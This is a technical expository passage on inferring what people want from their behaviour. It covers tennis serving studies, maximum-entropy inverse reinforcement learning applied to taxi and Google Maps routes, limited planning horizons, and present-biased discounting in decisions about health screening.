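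The computed policies are simple. Against Nadal, who is left-handed, Djokovic should generally hit first serves to the backhand and second serves wide, which is Nadal's backhand from the right side of the court and his forehand from the left. Nadal would soon notice, and Anderson and colleagues do not advise players to adopt these policies. They also computed a mixed policy that is harder to detect. In their simulations of Federer serving to Djokovic, the mixed policy did better than Federer's actual policy but not as well as the simple policy.

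Even as estimates of a temporary gain, the figures may be too high. The calculation picks the direction with the best estimated result in each state, and some directions look best by luck. Suppose every direction truly wins 65 per cent of points, and the record contains 200 first serves in each of the three directions from each side of the court. The observed win rates then have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so the best-looking direction will appear to win about 68 per cent on average. This creates an apparent gain of about four percentage points in the chance of winning a game. The estimated gains for Federer are 5.9 and 6.5 percentage points. Luck is less likely to account for all of the 20-percentage-point gain for Nadal serving to Djokovic.

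To check for this problem, Anderson and colleagues kept the computed policy fixed and drew 500 alternative sets of probabilities around their estimates. The policy still won more games than the players' own. But a direction that looks good by luck in the original estimates will also look good in most of the draws, because the draws are centred on those estimates. The p-values have a related weakness, because the test assumes that errors go both ways, yet the computed policy can never look worse than the actual one on the estimates used to compute it. Computing the policy from some matches and testing it on others would be more convincing.

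Servers may also know things that aren't in the record, as Zurcher did. A reviewer raised this objection, and Anderson and colleagues replied that their policies increase the average chance of winning even though they use less information than the player has. But they estimated the success of each direction from the times the server chose it. If he serves left mainly when he sees the receiver leaning right, their estimate of how well he would do by always serving left is too high.

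### Inferring what the server believes

Rust fixed Zurcher's beliefs and inferred his costs. Anderson and colleagues instead fixed the server's reward as winning and asked what he would have to believe about his serves for his actual choices to be optimal. They added a random shock of size σ to the value of each serve direction, so the server follows a softmax policy.

Suppose a server chooses between two directions and serves left 60 per cent of the time, and σ = 0.01. The softmax formula then implies that he believes serving left raises his chance of winning by 0.01 × log(0.6/0.4), or 0.4 percentage points. If the true advantage is 5 points, he underestimates it by 4.6 points. Most estimates of σ were about 0.01 or smaller, so a server who mixes directions must believe they are almost equally good.

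Anderson and colleagues tried three assumptions about what the server maximises: his chance of winning the game, the point, or only the current serve, ignoring any second serve. Maximising the chance of winning the game fitted best for only one pair, Djokovic serving to Nadal. Maximising the point fitted best for four pairs and maximising the serve for three. For the other two, a flexible description of the choices fitted better than any of these models. Except for Djokovic serving to Nadal, the game-winning model generally required assuming that the server was much too pessimistic about his chances. Nadal won about 79 per cent of his service games against Federer, but the beliefs that best fit his choices under this model imply only 64 per cent.

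Anderson and colleagues concluded that the players' main problem is mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than an inability to optimise. This fits the finding that players lose little by planning only one point ahead. But the estimated probabilities had to fit the results of the serves as well as the players' choices, so they are a compromise between the two. The model also leaves out any concern that the receiver will learn, so a server who knows that left is better, but sometimes goes right to remain unpredictable, would appear to believe that the two are almost equally good.

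### Winning games with fewer points

All these tests assume that the player cares only about winning the current game. But a match can last for hours, so he may also want to save energy. Yoshizawa, Kawamoto and Takeshita (2026), in *Rules create unequal rewards*, therefore considered two aims together, winning games and playing fewer points per game.

Effort matters much more at some scores than at others. Suppose a receiver wins 39 per cent of points. When he trails 0–3, he loses the game if he loses the next point, and has only a 4.4 per cent chance of winning the game if he wins it. When he leads 3–2, he wins the game if he wins the next point, and still has a 29 per cent chance if he loses it. The next point is therefore about 16 times as important to the outcome of the game at 3–2 as at 0–3.

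Yoshizawa and colleagues measured how often each of 84 men and 94 women won the point at each of 18 scores, using 226,795 games from Grand Slam tournaments between 2012 and 2022. They used a search algorithm to redistribute each player's success among the scores while keeping the player's average rate of winning points almost fixed. The result is a *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes at which the player cannot win more games without also playing more points per game.

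Two women in the data each won 39 per cent of points when receiving. One won 30 per cent of her receiving games and played 6.3 points per game, while the other won 22 per cent and played 6.7. The first did better on both aims, so no weighting of winning games against playing fewer points would make the second player's results preferable. The first player won 64 per cent of points when leading 3–2 but only 29 per cent when trailing 0–3.

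Players who won more than 70 per cent of their matches were closer to their own frontiers than those who won less than half, for both sexes and for both serving and receiving. The gap was large. When men were receiving, a random player from the stronger group would be closer to his frontier than a random player from the weaker group about seven times out of eight. The efficient pattern involves winning fewer points when far behind, and the top players generally came closer to it, although the difference was not statistically significant for men's serving. An observer who assumed that players want only to win the current game would see the drop in points won as a failure to try.

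But the study measured points won, not effort, and differences between opponents can produce the same pattern. Suppose a receiver always tries equally hard, wins 45 per cent of points against a weak server and 30 per cent against a strong one, and meets both equally often. He falls behind 0–3 more often against the strong server and leads 3–0 more often against the weak one, so on average he wins 35 per cent of points at 0–3 and 42 per cent at 3–0. Yoshizawa and colleagues found no major differences in the strength of opponents faced by the groups of players, but opponent strength could still differ between scores. They also note that the study cannot show that efficient allocation causes success.

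### Preferring a long rally

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, asked whether players give up points because they enjoy winning rallies. He studied how safely players serve instead of which direction they choose. A safer serve lands in more often, but the receiver is also more likely to return it. In Dupuy's model, the server maximises

chance of winning the point + δ × chance of winning it in a rally

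A player with δ = 0 cares only about winning, while one with δ = 1/3 values a point won in a rally a third more than a point won with an unreturned serve.

Dupuy estimated δ for 151 men, using data from the Match Charting Project. The estimates averaged about a third. They were positive for 119 players, significantly so for 76, and significantly negative for three. The estimate was 0.32 for Federer (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.42) and 0.05 for Carlos Alcaraz (−0.12 to 0.26).

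According to these estimates, the average player would win 0.39 percentage points more of his service points if he cared only about winning. Against an equal opponent, this would raise his chance of winning a five-set match from 50 to 52.4 per cent. Dupuy calculated that it would add about $33,000, or 13.5 per cent, to his expected prize money at the 2025 US Open. The median gain was about $13,000.

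Dupuy assumed that the players optimise, rather than testing whether they do, and used that assumption to calculate δ. The model has six unknowns for each player, which he found from four observed success rates and two conditions for optimality. It can therefore reproduce a player's behaviour without showing that he enjoys rallies. The optimality conditions alone establish a positive δ for only eight players. For most of the others, the conclusion also depends on assumptions about how success changes as the serve becomes safer.

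Klaassen and Magnus (2009), in *The Efficiency of Top Agents*, had used a similar model of serving but assumed that players care only about winning points. They rejected the hypothesis that servers make this trade-off optimally, but found that the inefficiencies were small. Dupuy interprets these inefficiencies as chances of winning that players give up for enjoyment.

### A mistake or a different aim

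Serving data alone may not settle this, as a simple example shows. Suppose a firm second serve lands in 85 per cent of the time, and when it does, the server wins 25 per cent of points outright and 35 per cent in a rally. A safe serve lands in 95 per cent of the time, and then the server wins 13 per cent outright and 40 per cent in a rally. The server wins 51.0 per cent of points overall with the firm serve and 50.35 per cent with the safe one, so a player who wants only to win should choose the firm serve.

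He might choose the safe serve for any of three reasons. He may enjoy rallies, and any δ above 0.08 would be enough to explain the choice. He may hate double faults, and counting each one as an extra loss of 0.07 of a point would also be enough. Or he may believe that the firm serve wins 59 per cent of points when it lands in, when the true figure is 60. In the first two cases he is optimising something other than winning, while in the third he is trying to win and has made a small mistake.

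If players were saving energy, they would prefer unreturned serves, but Dupuy found the opposite. He also estimated a model in which players dislike double faults. If this dislike explained their serves, its estimated strength should not depend on how often a player wins outright, after controlling for the safety of his serves and his overall success. It did, which counts against the model. The comparison does not rule out mistaken beliefs, because Dupuy assumed that players know the true probabilities and maximise perfectly.

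Serving data cannot separate a player's aims from his errors without an assumption about one of them, but experiments could help. Anderson and colleagues suggest field experiments to test whether their computed policies win more games. An experimenter could also give players accurate figures for their own serves. A player who chose the safe serve because of a mistaken belief should switch to the firm one if he accepts the figures, while a player who enjoys rallies should keep serving as before. A player who dislikes double faults would not switch either. To tell these last two apart, the experimenter could, for example, offer a safe serve that seldom leads to a rally.

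## Drivers' routes, noisy choice and limited planning

A driver's aim is less clear than a tennis player's. A driver who takes the slower of two roads may dislike left turns, want to avoid a school, or not know the faster road. Anyone who wants to predict or recommend routes has to infer what drivers care about, and the evidence is noisy because drivers often take different routes between the same two places. Machine-learning researchers developed *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* for this problem. It leads to the same softmax policy that Rust used for Zurcher, but from a different assumption.

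### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method using GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The records covered more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The researchers divided them into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips and kept 7,403 to test it.

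The state is the road segment the driver is on, and an action is a move onto the next segment. The network had more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves. In the model, a move always has the same result. Future costs are not discounted, since they stop when the driver reaches his destination.

Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 *features*: the miles driven on each type of road, at each level of speed and on roads with different numbers of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The cost of a route is a weighted sum of its features, and the task is to find the weights. The weights are the same for every destination, so trips to different places can all help to estimate them.

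On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, and 53.0 per cent of the test trips matched the prediction over at least 90 per cent of their distance. Rawat and Rust describe the first figure as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths, but it measures average shared distance. The model was given the start and end of each trip. With the same information, a simple prediction that drivers take the fastest route scored 72.4 per cent on the first measure and 43.1 per cent on the second. The inferred preferences therefore added about 6 and 10 percentage points.

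These scores also cannot be used to estimate how often taxi drivers choose sensible routes, because the researchers discarded trips with many loops, which included some of the driving that would have been hardest to explain as efficient.

### The least committed policy

Suppose that three routes between two places take 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and that drivers take 10.6 minutes on average. Many splits would give this average. For example, 40 per cent of drivers might take the first route and 60 per cent the second, or 70 per cent might take the first and 30 per cent the third. But both of these splits leave one route unused, which the average gives us no reason to assume.

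Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of *maximum entropy* to choose between such possibilities. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a set of probabilities P is spread. The principle is to pick the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that match the observed averages, to avoid assuming anything beyond those averages.

Let Pᵢ be the probability of route i and mᵢ its length in minutes. To maximise the entropy while keeping the average at 10.6 and the total probability at 1, we attach a multiplier to each condition, θ and μ, and set the derivative to zero:

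−log Pᵢ − 1 − θmᵢ − μ = 0, and therefore Pᵢ is proportional to e^(−θmᵢ)

An average of 10.6 minutes requires θ = 0.64, which gives the three routes probabilities of 55, 29 and 15 per cent. The multiplier θ acts as a penalty per minute. With more features, each has its own multiplier, and the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of minus its total penalty.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general version, in which the agent chooses an action in each state. For given weights, the problem is to maximise expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's choices. Suppose we know the value Q(s, a) of each action in a state, including the entropy of later choices. We then choose the probabilities π(a | s) to maximise

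Σ π(a | s) [ Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) ]

If we again set the derivative to zero, we find that π(a | s) is proportional to e^Q(s, a) and the maximum is log Σ e^Q(s, a). These are the softmax policy and the value of a state from Rust's model with σ = 1. Here they follow from matching averages while assuming as little else as possible, whereas Rust assumed a distribution for the unseen shocks.

To find the weights, we can start with a guess and compare the model's average feature counts with the drivers'. In the example, θ = 0.5 predicts an average of 10.68 minutes, which is too long, so the penalty per minute must be higher. θ = 1 predicts 10.42 minutes, which is too short. The difference between the predicted and observed averages is the slope of the log-likelihood, so the likelihood of the drivers' routes is highest where the two averages agree, at θ = 0.64.

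If the drivers' true cost is a weighted sum of the same features, a policy that matches their average feature counts has the same expected cost as theirs, even if the estimated weights are wrong. But the policy doesn't necessarily choose routes in the same proportions as the drivers. If 70 per cent of them took the first route and 30 per cent the third, the model would still predict 55, 29 and 15 per cent for the three routes.

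### When outcomes are random

In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues maximised the entropy of whole paths. This works on a road network where every move has only one possible result. When outcomes are random, a path's entropy includes the randomness of the outcomes as well as the randomness of the agent's choices. A policy can then increase the entropy by choosing actions with more random outcomes, and Gleave and Toyer show that the resulting model can wrongly predict that an agent will take bad risks.

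Suppose a driver can take a road that always takes 3 minutes or a shortcut over a level crossing. The shortcut takes 1 minute if the crossing is open and 21 if it is closed, with equal probability, so it takes 11 minutes on average. The path model weights each path by the probability of its outcomes times e⁻ᵗ, where t is the travel time in minutes. This gives 0.5 × e⁻¹ = 0.184 for the shortcut with the crossing open, almost nothing for the shortcut with the crossing closed, and e⁻³ = 0.050 for the ordinary road. The model therefore predicts that the driver takes the shortcut on 79 per cent of trips, as if he could influence whether the crossing is open.

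*Causal entropy* avoids this by counting only the randomness of each action, given the state the agent has reached. Under the softmax policy, the driver then compares average costs of 11 and 3 minutes and takes the shortcut about once in 3,000 trips. If real drivers avoided the crossing, an analyst who used the path model might have to invent a dislike of level crossings to explain it.

Random outcomes also affect the fitting. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that maximum likelihood and a min-max method that underlies the causal-entropy approach are equivalent on any finite set of records if the result of each move is certain, as it is in the taxi model. If outcomes are random, the two are equivalent only with unlimited data, because in a finite record some agents have better luck than average.

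### Three readings of one formula

The softmax policy describes how often drivers take each route, but not why their choices vary. In the example, a penalty of 0.64 per minute gives the same probabilities as a penalty of one per minute with σ = 1/0.64, or 1.56 minutes. At least three explanations of the drivers' behaviour lead to these probabilities.

A driver may have tastes the analyst cannot see, as Rust assumed of Zurcher. On some days he needs petrol or wants to pass the bakery, and he takes the route that is best for him that day. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) applies this account to drivers in a large Brazilian city.

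He may instead *make mistakes*. If he misjudges the value of each route by a random amount with the same distribution as Rust's shocks, and takes the route that looks best, he chooses each route with the same probability as in Rust's model. But the shocks are now errors in his estimates and bring him no benefit.

Or *precise choice may take effort*. Picking a route at random takes no thought, while always finding the fastest takes a lot. Suppose the driver's effort equals σ times the amount by which the entropy of his choice falls below that of a random pick. The softmax policy is again the best compromise between time and effort.

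Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that hidden tastes with Rust's distribution give the same policy in every state as a reward for entropy. Both explanations therefore assign the same probability to every record of states and actions, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. But they have very different implications for a navigation company deciding whether to send every driver along the 10-minute route.

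| Why the driver varies | Effect of always sending him by the 10-minute route |
|---|---|
| Tastes the analyst cannot see | He loses the equivalent of 0.92 minutes a trip |
| Mistakes | He gains 0.60 minutes |
| Precise choice is costly | He gains the equivalent of 0.79 minutes |

If the driver took the slower routes by mistake, he saves 0.60 minutes, the difference between 10.6 and 10. If choosing precisely takes effort, he also saves effort equivalent to 0.19 minutes. If he had good reasons for the slower routes, he saves the same 0.60 minutes but gives up advantages equivalent to 1.52 minutes.

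Better data can reduce the variation that all three readings could explain. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, lets the taxi drivers' preferences depend on context. If drivers avoid a road only at rush hour, a model that omits the time of day will treat this as noise, although the drivers are neither making a mistake nor saving effort.

Route data can also test a different account of mistakes, which assumes that the driver knows how good the best remaining route is after each turn, but chooses each turn with some randomness and ignores the chance that he will err again later. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In the turn-by-turn model, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so the route that has its first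 road to itself gets 50 per cent and the others get 25 per cent each.

In Pittsburgh, routes predicted from the costs inferred with the turn-by-turn model closely matched 50.8 per cent of test trips, compared with 53.0 per cent for the maximum-entropy model. This is some evidence against the kind of mistake assumed in the turn-by-turn model, but it doesn't affect the account in which drivers misjudge whole routes.

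### Google Maps and a limited planner

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) applied these methods to a road network with about 200 million states. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to train the model and another 10 million to test it. Their largest model has 360 million parameters, and nearly every one adjusts the reward for a single road segment.

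They compared its routes with the fastest ones and with those from a hand-tuned model, which adds penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table shows the percentage of trips on which each model's best route matched the driver's exactly.

| | Fastest route | Hand-tuned costs | Inferred costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, worldwide | 38.9 | 42.8 | 49.6 |
| Two-wheelers, nine metropolitan areas | 45.1 | 44.8 | 55.6 |

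Barnes and colleagues report relative improvements of 15.9 and 24.1 per cent over the hand-tuned model, or about 7 and 11 percentage points. Matching a route exactly is hard because the average car trip crossed about 100 road segments, but their model still failed to do so on half of the trips.

The inferred costs can reflect errors in the map as well as drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large bonus for the gated segment, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. The bonus improves the predicted route, but it is not evidence that drivers prefer gated roads. The drivers were also using the app's navigation, so their routes may partly reflect its suggestions. As in Pittsburgh, the researchers removed trips with loops.

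The maximum-entropy model takes a lot of computation to fit on such a large network because it sums over every possible route, including those that loop. That sum may not be finite. If every junction offers two ways on, for example, the number of routes doubles with each step, so their total weight shrinks with length only if each step costs more than log 2, or about 0.69. Barnes and colleagues prove the general condition and report that training became unstable when costs were too close to zero.

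Their alternative, *receding-horizon inverse planning*, considers all the possibilities only for the next H steps:

1. Find the cheapest route to the destination from every road segment, and use its cost as the first estimate of the cost-to-go.
2. Apply the smoothed Bellman equation H times. The values then take account of every possible sequence of H moves, each followed by the cheapest route from wherever it ends.
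3. Predict the driver's first H moves with the softmax policy, and assume that he follows the cheapest route after that.

A driver with a small H still takes the whole trip into account, but he considers only one way of completing it after the first H moves. He is therefore not short-sighted in the way that a low discount factor would make him.

Changing H turns this planner into several older methods. Apart from an adjustment to the costs, H = 0 gives maximum margin planning, which has no random choice. H = 1 gives the turn-by-turn model, and no limit on H gives the maximum-entropy model. The table shows the percentage of exact matches in the nine metropolitan areas, with the same form of cost function throughout.

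| Steps considered in full | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| 1 | 49.9 | 55.5 |
| Limited (2, 10 and 100 tried) | 50.3 | 55.6 |
| Unlimited | 50.1 | 54.9 |

A horizon H of ten steps gave the best accuracy, and training was 70 per cent faster than with the maximum-entropy model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all paths within some horizon and approximate beyond it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The limited planner beat the next-best model by only about 0.2 percentage points for both cars (p = 0.051) and two-wheelers (p = 0.122). A finite H also avoids the instability in training, so the planner's small advantage might have nothing to do with how drivers think. The results also don't show how drivers make mistakes, because the turn-by-turn model did slightly worse than the maximum-entropy model for cars but better for two-wheelers.

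### Inferring how far people plan

Even if a short horizon had a clear advantage, that would not show that people plan that way. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) simulated experts with a true discount factor of 0.99 and inferred their rewards using other values. In all four tasks, a discount factor below 0.99 gave policies closer to those of the experts.

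The reason is overfitting. With a higher discount factor, more policies can be optimal for some reward function, so it is easier to choose the wrong one from a small set of data. Lowering the discount factor reduces this error but makes the planning less accurate, and the best compromise is below the true value. This result doesn't apply directly to the Google planner, because its horizon is not a discount factor. But the planner's model has more than three parameters for every training trip, so a simpler planner could predict better there too, without describing the driver more accurately.

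Better evidence of limited planning would come from cases where the costs stay the same but the best plan becomes harder to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the path to the orange star is harder to work out but not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. A softmax policy based on the true values cannot explain the change, because those values are the same in both mazes. An agent that searches only a few moves ahead would behave this way.

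Jacob and colleagues infer how deeply an agent searches together with its goals. They assume that the agent searches for some number of steps, stops, and acts on its best estimate. For each observed action, they compute its probability at every depth and average these probabilities using an estimated distribution of depths. This is feasible because a search to 20 steps also produces the results for all smaller depths.

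They first tried this on five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. The method recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves. A model that added softmax noise to optimal planning predicted 20 per cent and could not distinguish the five agents. Because Jacob and colleagues had built the agents to follow their own model, including its rule for estimating the value of a position, this tested the method rather than how people plan.

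They then applied it to people playing chess and to a game in which one player describes a colour so that a partner can pick it out from three colours. In the colour game, depth is the number of rounds the players reason about each other's reasoning. The method predicted behaviour at least as well as softmax noise, and the inferred depths were correlated with the players' skill and the difficulty of the task. This suggests the depths measure something real, although the players could also differ in what they know about good positions or helpful words.

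Another approach is to compare people who want the same thing but plan over different horizons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents two algorithms that infer one reward function for a group of experts and a separate discount factor for each expert. The algorithms assume that the experts share the same rewards, which is reasonable for chess players who all want to win, but less so for drivers with different errands.

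A test for drivers could use two shortcuts that save the same time on the same kinds of road, where only one begins with a turn away from the destination. Drivers who compare whole routes should take both equally often, unless the shortcuts differ in some way the analyst hasn't recorded. If drivers take the one that begins with a turn away less often, telling them about it would help to show whether they had failed to find it or dislike it, much as accurate figures could for tennis servers.

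## Postponed health screening and inconsistent discounting

Unlike a driver who misses a shortcut, a person can find the best plan, intend to carry it out, and then not do so. Consider a woman who can have a health screening with a burden of 6, in time and discomfort, and a benefit of 10 a year later. She needs it only once and can go in any year. She barely discounts between one future year and the next, so γ is close to 1, but she gives everything after the present year half weight.

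Going today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 to her, so she stays at home. Going next year is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2, so she plans to go then. When next year comes, the cost is immediate, so going is again worth −1 and she puts it off once more.

An analyst who sees that she never goes and assumes ordinary discounting with γ close to 1 will conclude that the benefit is worth less than 6 to her. A health service that relied on this estimate might stop offering her a screening she wants to have had.

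The analyst could instead keep the benefit at 10 and infer that γ is 0.5, which also makes going today worth −1. But a woman with that discount factor values going next year at 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so she would never book an appointment. If people regularly book appointments and then cancel them, that is therefore evidence against ordinary discounting, unless going turns out to be harder on the day than they expected.

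### Which discounting keeps a plan attractive

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who reconsiders a plan will stick to it, assuming nothing unexpected happens. He distinguished two reasons for giving a future date more or less weight. Someone may care more about champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason stays the same as the date approaches. Or he may care less about it because the date is far away, and that reason weakens each day, so only discounting by delay can make him change his plan.

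Let D(d) be the weight on something d years away, and suppose someone is dividing a sum of money between several years. In the best plan, an extra pound has the same weighted value in every year, since otherwise they could gain by moving money from one year to another. The plan remains best a year later only if the relative weights of the remaining years have not changed. The weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is D(2)/D(1) in 1956 and D(1)/D(0) in 1957. For such ratios to be equal at every delay, each year's weight must be the same fraction γ of the previous year's, so D(d) = γᵈ. This is exponential discounting, which the Bellman equation uses.

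Economists usually describe the woman's discounting with the *present-bias* model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The weights on successive years are

1, βγ, βγ², βγ³, …

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies every future year. (It is separate from the β that some economists write for γ.) With β = 1 the model reduces to exponential discounting.

Suppose a man has 100 to spend over three years and values spending C in a year at log C. His best plan divides the money in proportion to the weight he gives each year. With β = 0.5 and γ = 1 the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so he plans to spend 50, 25 and 25. A year later the weights on the last two years are 1 and 0.5, so he spends 33 of the remaining 50 and leaves himself 17. An ordinary discounter with γ = 0.5 plans to spend 57, 29 and 14 and keeps to that plan, even though he is more impatient than the first man about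 the third year.

### Two value functions instead of one

In the Bellman equation, the value function gives both the highest total the agent can achieve from a state and the value the agent's earlier self attached to reaching that state. With present bias, these two values differ. Today's self gives next year's benefits a weight of βγ relative to today's costs. When today's self compares next year with the year after, β multiplies both, so the later year's relative weight is γ, but next year's self will make the same comparison with a weight of βγ.

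The model therefore needs two functions. Let W(s, a) be the value that today's self maximises, and V(s) the value that an earlier self attaches to reaching state s:

W(s, a) = r(s, a) + βγ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action with the highest W in state s. V is calculated using that action rather than by maximising over actions.

The consequences are easier to see with a milder bias, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, and the same screening. Going now is worth W = −6 + 0.72 × 10 = 1.2 to today's self, so she would rather go now than never. An earlier self values the same visit at V = −6 + 0.8 × 10 = 2. An ordinary discounter with γ = 0.8 would go at once, because waiting a year would reduce the value from 2 to 1.6.

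Whether the woman goes now depends on what she expects to do later. If she expects to go next year, waiting is worth 0.72 × 2 = 1.44, which is more than 1.2, so she waits. If she expects to put it off next year and go the year after, V next year is only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so waiting is worth 0.72 × 1.6 ≈ 1.15 and she goes now.

Her policy is therefore an equilibrium between her present and future selves, in which each self's choice is the best one given what the later selves will do. Going only in even years, going only in odd years, and tossing a fair coin every year to decide are all equilibria. Going at the first opportunity is not, because she would wait if she expected to go next year. Never going is not an equilibrium either, because she would rather go now than never.

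The proof that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution fails here. Let v be the value of reaching next year without having had the screening. If v = 1.6, she goes now, and the updated value is 2. If v = 1.7, she waits, and the updated value is 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36. Raising v by 0.1 lowers the result by 0.64, so the update is neither monotone nor a contraction. Value iteration from zero alternates between 2 and 1.6 without converging.

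Random shocks like those in Rust's model of Zurcher solve part of the problem. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov prove in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, with such shocks, an agent who foresees her own choices always has an equilibrium policy that stays the same from period to period. The shocks make her choice probabilities change smoothly with what she expects of her later selves. A standard theorem then guarantees at least one set of probabilities that she will follow if she expects her later selves to follow it too. There may be more than one such set, so an analyst who knows all of the woman's preferences may still be unable to predict what she will do.

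### People who foresee their reversals

Economists call a person who correctly predicts her later choices *sophisticated*, and one who expects her later selves to follow today's plan *naive*. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, the naive woman expects to go next year, so she waits. She makes the same mistake every year and never goes, although her bias is only 10 per cent. If the offer ends after ten years, she goes in the tenth. A sophisticated woman with the same preferences reasons back from that deadline and predicts that she would go in year ten, wait in year nine, go in year eight, and so on, so she goes in year two.

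Foresight is less useful when the bias is strong. In the original example, with β = 0.5, going today is worth −1 to the sophisticated woman whatever she expects to do later, so she doesn't go either. But she foresees making the same choice next year, and would like to commit herself now to going then. She could agree today to forfeit 2 if she misses next year's appointment. Next year, going will be worth −1 and not going −2, so she will go. A naive woman sees no need for such an agreement, because she already expects to go.

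Strotz described both responses. A person may precommit, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him up and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Or he may accept that his later selves will depart from the plan he prefers now, and choose the best plan that they will follow, which is the equilibrium described above.

Ordinary behaviour doesn't always distinguish the two types. If the man with 100 to spend is sophisticated, he knows that next year he will take two thirds of what is left. He still spends 50, 33 and 17, like the naive man, because with logarithmic values how he later divides the remainder doesn't affect how much he wants to leave now. An observer could tell them apart by offering a savings account that locks the money away until the third year, which only the sophisticated man has a reason to want.

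In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) start from preferences of this kind, between whole decision problems, and give conditions under which they fit Strotz's planner. They also show that Strotz's model may not be well defined when a problem has infinitely many choices, and propose an approximation that no data could distinguish from it.

### Inferring preferences from broken plans

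Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built these biases into a method for inferring what someone wants. Their agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. An agent weights a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), a hyperbolic curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens.

Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and is three steps away, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 and is five steps away. At the start, the doughnut has a discounted value of 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal 10/6 = 1.67, so the agent sets off for the café. If the route passes the doughnut shop, then at its door the doughnut has a value of 6 and the meal 10/3 = 3.3, so the agent goes in.

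The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict their own later choices. To predict its choice d steps ahead, the naive agent discounts from the current step, as if its later self would also discount from that step. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, as its later self will when it chooses. It may therefore take a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop.

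Evans and colleagues assigned prior probabilities to the agent's tastes, beliefs, discount rate, type and amount of softmax noise, then calculated how well each combination explained an observed route. When an agent heads for the café but stops for a doughnut, it is likely that either its choices are very noisy or it is naive and values the café more than the doughnut, but not by too much. In another case, an agent chose the doughnut shop on two of three trips and took a detour to the café on the third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

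Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this could also be an even split. In another experiment, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had seen it choose the café twice before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it.

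Without that background, people more often thought that the agent didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop, or that it wrongly believed a noodle shop was open. The model also rated false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. A single route therefore can't show that someone is present-biased. The model's agreement with human judges doesn't show that its inferences are correct, since people may share mistaken ideas about one another. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard was a priority for later work.

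### The mammography study and its disputed proof

*Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2015) is the best-known attempt to estimate present bias in health screening. Fang and Wang studied women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, an X-ray examination for breast cancer, using the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that follows older Americans. Their method builds on the approach of Hotz and Miller, which first estimates choice probabilities from the data, and extends it to people who discount as in the β and γ model. It adds a third number, β̃, which is the present-bias factor that a woman expects her later selves to have. If β̃ equals β she is sophisticated, if it equals 1 she is naive, and in between she foresees only part of her bias. Fang and Wang found evidence of both present bias and naivety.

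These estimates mean little unless the data are enough to separate the three numbers from one another and from the women's tastes. As in Zurcher's case, the observed choices give only enough equations to determine the utilities, leaving none for β, β̃ and γ. Fang and Wang added equations by assuming that some variables affect a woman's future but not what she gains or loses from a mammogram today. They claimed that with at least four such restrictions the model is "generically" identified, meaning that for almost all data sets only one set of parameters fits.

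Fang and Wang's proof used a theorem that a system with more equations than unknowns has no solution for almost all values of the data. They argued that the true parameters must solve the system, since the data came from those parameters, and concluded that no other parameters do.

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this conclusion does not follow. The theorem has no implications for data sets that the model can produce, because they all belong to the negligible set that "almost all" leaves out.

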